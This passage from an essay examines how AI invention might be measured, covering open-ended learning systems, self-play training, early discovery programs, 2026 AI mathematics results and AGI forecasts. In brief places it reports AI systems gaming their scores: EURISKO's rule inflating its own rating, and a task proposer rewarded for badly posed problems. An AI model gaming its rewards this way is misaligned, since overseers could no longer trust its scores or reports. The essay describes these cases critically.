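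GPT-4o's code compiled in 30% of trials when it had no examples to follow, and none of those games had a solvable level. With published games in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, 80% compiled and 55% had at least one solvable level. Examples help a model write in an uncommon language, but they also give it more to copy. The paper doesn't compare the generated games with the published ones, so we can't tell how much the model copied. The paper's best example, by o1, is a tricky but sensible 34-move puzzle in which the player pushes and pulls crates onto targets, but crate-pushing is one of the oldest kinds of computer puzzle.

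Earle and colleagues also found that the most complex games often had broken mechanics. In one, a wizard who should teleport through walls sometimes destroys them instead, and the solution exploits this. A measure of distance would probably give such accidents high scores, since few published games contain them. Some accidents make good games, but novelty alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Surprising, but learnable

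The best-known attempt to define what makes new things worth attention is by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be games, theorems or anything else, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

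- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stopped learning today, there would always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. But the more the observer has seen, the easier any given future artifact is to predict.

A repeating sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 fails the novelty condition because once the observer knows the pattern, nothing later is any harder to predict. Random noise fails it too. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but once the observer knows that each number comes up a sixth of the time, the thousandth roll is no harder to predict than the next one. To show why learnability matters, Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who keeps switching a noisy television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise. Each channel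 can surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended if the successive versions of the program during training are treated as the artifacts. Later versions played moves that human experts thought unlikely, and people who studied its play improved, but new versions kept beating them. They don't require a real system to keep this up forever, and also allow for open-endedness over a limited period. AdA, for example, an agent trained on up to 25 billion variants of tasks in a 3D world, stopped producing much that was new after about a month.

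The definition excludes noise and repetition, but a dull system can still satisfy it. Suppose a machine tosses a bent coin once a day and prints a list of all the results so far. If the observer's error is the total over the list, longer lists are always harder to predict. Each list also improves the observer's estimate of how bent the coin is, so predictions keep getting slightly better. Both conditions hold forever, although there is only one number to learn. If the error is an average per toss instead, the machine fails the novelty condition. Whether the machine satisfies the definition therefore depends on which error the observer cares about. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and they count as interesting whatever the observer chooses to learn about.

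### Who is the observer?

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but learns nothing, an engineering student learns a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new. They give priority to human observers because people want inventions they can understand and use.

People also differ in what is new to them. In *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance* (2026), 18 students with excellent mathematics marks compared exam problems by AI models with problems by experienced designers, without knowing who had written each one. They preferred the AI problems for innovation and slightly preferred the human ones for coverage of the material. But students have seen far fewer exam problems than the people who set them, so a problem that is new to a student may be decades old.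 In a test of invention-level capability, the observer should know the field about as well as its specialists do.

An AI observer could read every published game and study a new one for the equivalent of years in a week. But it would measure what an AI can learn, and an AI has little left to learn about a game like Set. There may also be inventions that only an AI can learn from. These would count as open-ended if the definition's observer is an AI, but people could not check them or benefit much from studying them.

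### POET: inventing the course along with the runner

Some working systems make the observer part of the process, as a learner that has to solve whatever the system invents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used two-legged walkers in a simulated 2D world. POET starts with flat ground and repeats four steps:

1. It changes existing courses slightly, for instance by adding gaps, stumps or rough ground.
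2. It keeps the new courses that look hard enough to be a challenge but not hopeless.
3. It trains a separate walker on each course.
4. It periodically tries walkers on other courses, and lets a walker take over a course if it does better there.

A single run produced and solved a variety of difficult courses. Wang and colleagues then tried to solve the same courses by training from scratch and by training on a series of courses that led directly toward each target, but both methods failed on many of them. Transferring solutions between courses was essential. This is good evidence that the invented problems were useful, since solving them made other problems solvable.

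The courses mostly got harder without becoming a new kind of problem. A gap can get wider and a stump higher, but no sequence of gaps and stumps becomes a maze or a game with an opponent. The researchers point out that no amount of training on a fixed task will teach a system to write poetry or invent mathematics, so they vary the environment. But varying the environment has the same limit when the types of obstacle are fixed. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original system still struggled to balance creativity and optimization.

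### OMNI: asking a language model what is interesting

Requiring that a task be learnable still allows endless dull tasks, such as arranging the silverware in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter them out, on the theory that the model has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting from their writing. The system first looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then judges which are interesting, and the system makes the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

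In Crafter, a 2D game similar to Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 impossible ones. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, the possible tasks are unlimited, so GPT-4 proposed them and wrote code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

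| Choice of tasks | Crafter, all | Crafter, interesting | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The filter clearly helps an agent learn, even when the boring tasks count toward the total. But the test of judgement is much easier than it sounds. The researchers had already decided which Crafter tasks were boring, and the model mainly had to spot near-repetitions. In the kitchen, the two comparison methods drew on random tasks with up to ten steps, so the result partly shows that GPT-4 suggests tasks an agent can do, such as slicing a potato or finding the coffee machine. Choosing between two unfamiliar fields of mathematics takes a lot of taste, which isn't needed to prefer these tasks to a random string of ten actions.

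*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a check that resembles a researcher's literature search. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and uses a model to judge whether the task is interestingly different.

### Models that set their own exercises

Since 2025, researchers have used the same idea to train language models. One copy of a model (the proposer) writes tasks for another (the solver), as in Bailey and colleagues' work on Lean proofs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rewarding the proposer only when the solver fails leads to unsolvable noise, and rewarding it only when the solver succeeds leads to trivial tasks.

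Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used short Python programs, so that a computer could check every answer. Given two of a program, its input and its output, the solver has to work out the third. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

With eight attempts, a task the solver gets right six times earns 0.25, and one it gets right twice earns 0.75. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task it gets right only once. The formula therefore favors barely solvable tasks, although the aim was moderate difficulty.

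The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 without using any human-written tasks, and the model beat similar models trained on thousands of them. But learning to propose tasks contributed little. In a second 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4, which is about 80% of the full gain.

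A better proposer doesn't seem to help much either. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a small model on tasks the model wrote itself, on tasks from a fixed generator, and on tasks written by a model nearly seven times its size. The average gains were 10.9, 10.9 and 11.2 correct answers out of 46, respectively. The experiment could have missed a difference of about two answers, but the paper's explanation is plausible. When a task is a short program with one correct output, there is little room to write a better one. Such tasks also have little depth, because once one is solved there is nothing more to learn about it.

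### Harder, or just different on the surface?

R-Zero, a similar system for mathematics problems in ordinary language, has no program to check the answers and no equivalent of a game's rules, which determine who won. It measures how far the solver's answers agree, and rewards the proposer most when the most common answer makes up half of them. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that the proposer settled on a narrow set of templates within two rounds. The share of problems with correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last, depending on the setup. The solver's answers can disagree because a problem is hard or because it is badly posed, so the proposer can earn its reward with either kind.

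*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure, in which problems look varied but need the same skill. For example, a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and wheels. R-Zero penalizes similar wording, so it misses this kind of repetition. R-Diverse translates each problem into a short program that would solve it, replaces names like "apples" with plain variables, and compares the programs with those from all earlier rounds. Measuring novelty by what a solver has to do would also catch some disguised games that a list of rule features would miss.

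Dineen and colleagues took a cruder approach, blocking a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that the proposer couldn't rely on fixed phrases. The table shows average scores on two different sets of mathematics tests for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Rounds | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 3 | 49.2 | 54.7 | Li and colleagues |
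| R-Diverse | 5 | 49.2 | 56.5 | Li and colleagues |
| R-Zero | 5 | 38.9 | 39.4 | Dineen and colleagues |
| Blocked vocabulary | 5 | 38.9 | 43.8 | Dineen and colleagues |

More varied problems seem to teach more, but the blocking isn't reliable, because the same setting lowered the score of a model half the size. To test whether the problems themselves were better, Dineen and colleagues took the last round's problems from several methods, kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained fresh models on them. The model trained on the varied problems averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on R-Zero's problems and 30.1 without training.

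The same kind of experiment could test whether a proposer's work deepens over time. Researchers could train one fresh model on problems from the first round and another on the same number from the last round. If the later problems are only harder, the second model should learn little that the first doesn't, and it may learn less.

Bailey and colleagues come closest to showing that solving invented problems leads to other results. Their proposer writes simpler theorems related to ones the solver has failed to prove. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. As the solver came closer to proving a theorem, it also trained on more of the invented problems related to it. Training the proposer mattered here because the solver soon exhausted what a frozen proposer could offer. The invented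 problems are worth solving because they help prove theorems people had already chosen. That is a sound test for exercises, but a problem that opened a new field could fail it. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without target theorems like these, or some way to check answers, even difficulty becomes hard to define.

### Can a score steer ambitious invention?

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who helped create both POET and OMNI, have a more basic objection to all this scoring. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that the steps leading to an ambitious invention usually don't resemble it. The people who developed vacuum tubes, for example, were not trying to build computers. A search that rewards resemblance to the goal will therefore discard the steps it needs.

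For example, if a walker in a maze is scored by how close it is to the exit, it will head straight toward the exit and get stuck in the nearest dead end, even though the way out may start in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which programs rewarded only for behaving in new ways learned to get through such mazes.

Searches for deep games could have the same trouble. Suppose a game scores 5 for depth. Adding rule A alone lowers the score to 4, adding rule B alone lowers it to 3, and adding both raises it to 9. A search that adds one rule at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 5. Nobody knows how common such traps are among games, but some rules do depend on others. A capturing rule, for example, is useless until the rest of the game gives players a reason to capture.

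One reply is to keep many different steps instead of following the best one. Quality-diversity searches such as GAVEL's do this, and POET goes further by letting a solution to one problem replace the current solution to another. POET still uses scores, but only to improve each walker on its own course. Its success supports Stanley and Lehman's point about single, distant goals and shows that scores are useful for nearby ones.

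Dropping scores altogether works badly in a large space. A maze has a limited number of places to visit, so a program that keeps going somewhere new will eventually find the exit. But the number of new games is unlimited, and nearly all are worthless, like the random ones Todd and colleagues tested.

OMNI, which is partly Stanley and Lehman's own answer, replaces the formula with a model of human interest. But the model still produces a score, and Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply if anyone trains a task generator to maximize it. They suggest correcting the model with new human ratings as often as necessary. This would be practical for kitchen tasks, which a person can judge at a glance, but if a game or field only proves interesting after months of study, the ratings would arrive too slowly to guide the search.

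The objection applies less to measuring inventions after the search is over. A program could search without any depth score, and researchers could then apply one only to what it found. They would still have to retest the top-scoring inventions in case they scored well by luck, but the score could not have led the search away from a strange and promising early step.

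## Can invention be measured in mathematics and science?

Game players can tell that they have learned something because they win more often. Mathematicians have no opponent, and their closest equivalent to a skill ladder is a list of problems in order of difficulty, which measures how good a solver is. To measure an invented concept, we would want to know how much it helps people solve harder problems, and that may take decades to find out. Programs that invent mathematics have therefore needed a quicker way to judge what is interesting.

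### AM and EURISKO

The first famous attempt was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and simple operations on them, and about 250 rules of thumb for what to try next. It proved nothing and instead looked for patterns in examples. It kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a new concept, and always did the one with the highest priority. Apart from some rescaling, the priority was

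√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the rating of one reason for doing the task. A is the rating of the type of action, F of the part of the concept that AM would fill in, and C of the concept itself. If a task has two reasons rated 0.3 and 0.4, and A, F and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, its priority is 0.5 × 0.62, or 0.31. Several reasons therefore give a task higher priority than just one of them would, and AM tended to return to concepts it already rated highly.

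Some rules raised a concept's rating, for instance when it turned out to have the same examples as a concept defined separately. Another rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM reached multiplication and divisors, it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. It then produced the statement that every number has a unique factorization into primes. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

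In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's accounts of his program AM. They found that the general method Lenat described did not match the details he gave of the program. Some crucial steps, including the one from sets to numbers, seemed to depend on very specific rules Lenat wrote. Lenat could also steer a run toward a concept by referring to it, and he himself recognized a list of numbers as the primes. Outsiders could not tell how much of the discovery was AM's.

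Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation that year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. To check whether two lists are equal, a Lisp program compares their first items and then compares the rest in the same way. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a program that only checks whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM worked largely because small changes to short Lisp programs often make mathematical sense. As the programs grew longer, small changes made sense less often, and AM stopped producing good concepts.

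Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed a fleet that helped him win a national tournament of a naval war game set in space, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win. One of EURISKO's rules raised its own rating without doing any useful work, by finding concepts that had done well and adding its name to the list of their creators.

### Scoring concepts and conjectures

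Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, had more explicit measures of interest. It built concepts with a few general operations, such as counting things or combining two conditions, and scored them on qualities such as novelty, complexity and the share of known examples they cover. One concept it built was the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name. So the concept was not new, but HR had picked out something that people had independently considered worth a paper.

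Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and links. It kept a conjecture only if no known graph was a counterexample and if, for at least one graph, it gave a tighter bound than every conjecture already stored. One conjecture it kept was that the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no links among them. In a chain of three points, for example, the average distance is 4/3 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and Graffiti's output led to dozens of papers. That is better evidence that the conjectures were interesting than any internal score, although Fajtlowicz chose which ones to circulate.

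Recent systems use language models. LeanConjecturer, from 2025, produced 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of formal mathematics. Only 3,776 were both well formed and too hard for a standard automatic proof tool, and passing that test is weak evidence that a conjecture is interesting. FERMAT is a system that makes definitions, conjectures and proofs. Also in 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write and improve the formulas it uses to score interest. These formulas beat handwritten ones in elementary number theory and finite fields. But the researchers judged each formula by how many concepts from a list of standard human ones it led FERMAT to find, so the experiment rewarded rediscovery and gave no credit for fruitful concepts missing from the list.

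### The problems solved in 2026

AI systems solved far more important problems in 2026, but people had posed all the famous ones.

| Problem | Who posed it | What AI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | Disproved it in May |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | Found a counterexample by July |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Proved it in November |

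Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the number eventually stays below n^(1+δ). The disproof shows that this fails for some δ. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a map made of polynomials passes a certain test at every point, other polynomials can undo it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, which Terence Tao described in July as extremely quick to verify.

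Since a solution can also contain an invention, we should ask whether any of these created a concept that others now use.

The clearest case so far suggests that invention can't be measured in mathematics and science. In October, an AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the AI instead found hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Number theorists who had pioneered some of the techniques then worked out what the proof does and what follows from it. The proof was a major advance that combined known ideas, much as Yavalath combined known rules.

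The proof of the full hypothesis may contain more that is new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. It builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. One step in that argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces it with very long chains of theta lifts, a known way of carrying certain symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed the length of the chains. Others could adopt long chains of theta lifts as a method, but the proof came out only on November 20, too recently for anyone to have built much on it.

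The form of the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis also makes invention harder to measure. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still took thirteen statements for granted. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this proof last. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) looks forward to learning more as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it".

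People may come to understand such a proof quickly. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, or 1/224 of the original length. That ratio is a poor measure of how powerful their concepts were, because Alpöge had padded his version as a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sernau's group also made a more readable edition about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that people don't always learn most from the shortest version of a proof.

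### Do AI proofs lead to new questions?

If an AI's solutions opened up new areas of study, we would expect them to leave mathematicians with new questions. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) looks for signs of this by comparing AI accounts of results on 11 problems with 58 human papers about the same problems. Ding trained simple classifiers on other papers to recognize, for example, the words and phrases typical of papers that pose open problems, then compared each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length.

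The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores. A positive number means that the AI texts scored higher.

| Quality of the text | AI minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to settle the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
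| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The result for later questions fits the view that AI solves problems without raising new ones, but a simpler explanation is that most of the human papers were written while the problems were still open. Those papers probably contained partial results, and so naturally ended by saying what remained to be done. A fairer comparison would use human papers that solved their problems completely. The classifiers also respond to wording, so a paper with ten worthless questions could outscore a paper with one great question. Ding describes the scores as measures of how the texts present research, and suggests checking whether later researchers take up the questions.

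### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Ding's study was partly a response to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted. In it, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new methods along the way, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those methods until they fit in a textbook. The signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy a rich source of ideas.

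Solving a hard problem was a good sign of a new concept when only people solved them, because people usually can't solve one without a new concept. An AI can search far more combinations of known ideas, so the sign becomes less reliable. In the terms used for depth scores, this is an extremal failure of a proxy. The October proof supports this argument, since experts had expected it to involve new concepts and it had none. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) identifies problem solving as the part of research whose implicit goals are furthest from its explicit ones.

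Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong. This is a good objection to the declaration's account of what mathematicians want, but it matters less for measuring invention, because even someone who only wants solutions needs a supply of problems worth solving.

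In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding is selective, since mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way. M. Levent Doğan argues that it would be strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently when universities and journals have long rewarded people for it. Both are right about past practice. Nguyen's point also suggests testing whether people build on a proof, since a proof they build on has been useful even if nobody ever fully understands it.

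Others have proposed replacements for the proxy. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants mathematicians to get credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they have for proofs of open problems. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examination. One could examine an AI inventor the same way, by asking where its new concept fails and what it would try next. This would show whether the AI understands its invention, but an AI could also defend a dull invention very well.

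Mathematicians disagree about how long people will keep an advantage in posing questions. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that problem framing and conceptual insight become more valuable as machines take over routine work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman within a few years, even at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt assumes superhuman AI and argues that human understanding could still deepen. De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. Neither game is solved in the strict sense, and people still study both.

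### The Einstein test

Hassabis's Einstein test is meant to avoid the long wait to learn whether a discovery is valuable by using one whose value we already know. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the necessary calculus around 1900. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein had been trying to extend relativity to gravity since 1907, and in 1911 he predicted that the sun bends starlight. The test therefore starts from a question that a person had already asked. The model would have to invent the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which makes the test harder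 than ordinary problem solving but easier than one where the model must also choose the question.

A small error in the cutoff date could spoil the test. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already used curved geometry, so training text up to the end of that year might include part of the answer. Later knowledge can also leak in through wrong dates in library records or modern introductions to old books. A modern model that helps train the old one to hold a conversation may also introduce modern assumptions.

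Two groups have trained models that come close to what the test needs. Ranke-4B, from researchers in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, each trained on 80 billion tokens (word fragments). In 2026, Alec Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud released talkie, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They found that its output nevertheless showed some knowledge of the Second World War. Its cutoff is also too late for the Einstein test, because general relativity was in textbooks by 1930. Neither project has shown a model discovering the theory.

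A failure by such a model wouldn't tell us much, because a small model trained on old newspapers and novels may just be bad at physics. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 450 times as many as Ranke-4B had. Researchers could add synthetic math exercises, but they would have to make sure the exercises included only what people knew in 1911.

Hints are harder to control. "Find a theory of gravity that fits with relativity" is a question Einstein asked himself, but "could gravity be a kind of geometry?" gives away the main idea. Choosing among the model's answers also helps it. If a model writes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that looks like Einstein's, the physicist has contributed a good deal, as Lenat did when he recognized the primes, so the model should have to choose its own final answer.

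It would be fairer to score a theory by its predictions than by its resemblance to Einstein's. General relativity says that light passing the edge of the sun bends by an angle of

4GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the sun's mass and radius. This gives 1.75 arcseconds, twice Einstein's 1911 figure, and astronomers first measured it in 1919. Mercury's orbit would be a weaker test, because its extra shift of 43 arcseconds a century was in the literature and a model could adjust a theory to fit.

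A genuine invention could fail even this test. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström completed a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity and seemed reasonable given the evidence at the time. It predicted that gravity wouldn't bend starlight. A model that came up with this theory would fail the test, although it would have done what an excellent physicist did. Passing also wouldn't show that a model can recognize a promising direction when nobody knows the answer, because we already know that general relativity was worth finding.

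The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a similar experiment that may be easier to control. In his "AlphaZero Test", which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes, a theorem prover has to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the numbers τ(1), τ(2), τ(3) and so on that appear when one multiplies out

q × (1 − q)²⁴ × (1 − q²)²⁴ × (1 − q³)²⁴ × …

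Ramanujan conjectured that his tau function τ(p) lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. When p is 2, τ(p) is −24 and the limits are about ±90.5. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using geometry that Alexander Grothendieck's school had spent years developing. An AI prover that started with almost no mathematics would probably have to invent a comparable theory, and a computer could check its proof. But the prover might instead find a long elementary argument, so people would still have to check whether the proof contained new concepts.

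### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

Most research ideas are much smaller than general relativity, so researchers can test them in months. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 language processing researchers and an AI agent to write ideas on the same assigned topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ones. But of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

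In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one of the ideas each. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

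This is some of the best evidence about machine ideas, because random assignment kept better researchers from choosing the better ideas. But 43 projects are too few to establish whether the AI or human ideas were better in the end, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The more lasting lesson is probably that people who only read an idea can't see that its experiment will fail or that an existing baseline already does as well. Their ratings are like the opinions of people who have read a game's rules but not played it.

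Reviewers can also miss copying. In another 2025 study, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-generated research documents for plagiarism. The experts found that 24% closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. A reviewer who didn't search for sources might have rated some of these as novel.

### Which measure comes closest to a skill ladder?

Counting papers is the easiest measure of invention but the least useful. By September 2026, monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv had about doubled in two years, to 40,363, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions rose again that month, to 42,152. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticizes OpenAI for spreading 372 mathematical results over 719 documents with poor explanations, and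 argues that ideas don't enter the canon until someone explains them properly. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which output soars while progress stalls.

Later use by others is a much more direct measure, but it can take decades to appear. Évariste Galois wrote down the ideas behind group theory by 1832, they appeared in print in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to build on them. Einstein used Riemann's geometry in general relativity about 60 years after Riemann introduced it. AI could shorten the delay by trying out new concepts as soon as they appear. It could also inflate the number of uses, because a lab's models could cite and reuse one another's concepts without anyone else finding them helpful. Use by people or systems that had no part in the invention is better evidence.

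Counting the fields that a concept links would be quicker, but it would give high scores to good combinations of old ideas as well as to good new concepts. The AI texts in Ding's study already did well on links between fields, and the October proof connected old ideas without adding a new one.

A more promising measure is how much a concept shortens proofs. If a set of theorems has proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on without the concept, and lengths L₁′, L₂′ and so on with it, the saving is

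(L₁ − L₁′) + (L₂ − L₂′) + … − D

where D is the length of the definition and the basic facts about it. A concept that takes 60 lines to set up and saves 12 lines in each of 40 proofs saves 420 lines overall. Logicians have proved that the possible savings are enormous, since some theorems have short proofs with lemmas but astronomically long ones without. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives a more ordinary example. He calls the proof of one of his best theorems "shockingly easy", at a few pages, once the preliminaries are right. A measure based on how hard the theorem was to prove would miss the value of those preliminaries.

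The saving is easy to game, though. An abbreviation for a common phrase could save thousands of lines without teaching anyone anything, and an inventor could choose theorems that suit the concept. A better test would have outsiders choose the theorems in advance and measure what a prover can prove with a fixed amount of computing time.

Suppose a prover solves 300 of 1,000 such theorems without the new concept and 340 with it. It then spends a month developing the theory of the concept, while an identical prover spends the month studying without it. If the first prover then solves 420 and the second 310, there was much more to learn about the concept than its definition. If they solve 342 and 310, the concept was useful but shallow. Researchers could repeat the comparison every month until the gap stopped growing, which would give the concept a learning curve like a game's.

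This experiment is practical for formal mathematics, but the prover will usually have been trained on most of human mathematics. A concept that would help people a great deal may help the prover only a little, or the prover may already have learned it under another name. In the experimental sciences, a new concept has to help researchers predict measurements as well as prove theorems, and the measurements can take years.

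## How should the ability to invent change AI forecasts?

Forecasters are trying to estimate when AI will match human abilities or take over AI research. Some expect it to take over research in 2027, so forecasters can't wait decades to see whether people build on a machine's concepts. How far evidence of invention should shift their estimates depends on whether AI has to invent anything to reach those milestones.

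### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, and he counts invention among the abilities today's systems lack. On this view, forecasters should expect AGI later.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that the ability to invent hypotheses was "clearly missing" from AI, and asked whether a system could invent Go. He then said AGI was probably three to five years away (2028 to 2030). A year later at Davos, he said five to ten years (2031 to 2036) in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that no number of solved Erdős problems would amount to true invention. In March 2026, he proposed inventing a game like Go as the standard. He gave no date but described the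 goal as "on the horizon".

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Hassabis's 2025 forecast of AGI within five years because he also listed several missing abilities that researchers have worked on for decades, and didn't seem sure the list was complete. The later dates he gave at Davos partly address this objection.

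The post proposes forecasting each missing ability separately and suggests that this would lengthen most people's timelines. It probably would, but the result depends on how the abilities are related. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of getting all five is 33% (0.8⁵) if they are independent, but 80% if one advance would deliver all of them. In the second case, multiplying the five probabilities would make AGI look much further away than it is.

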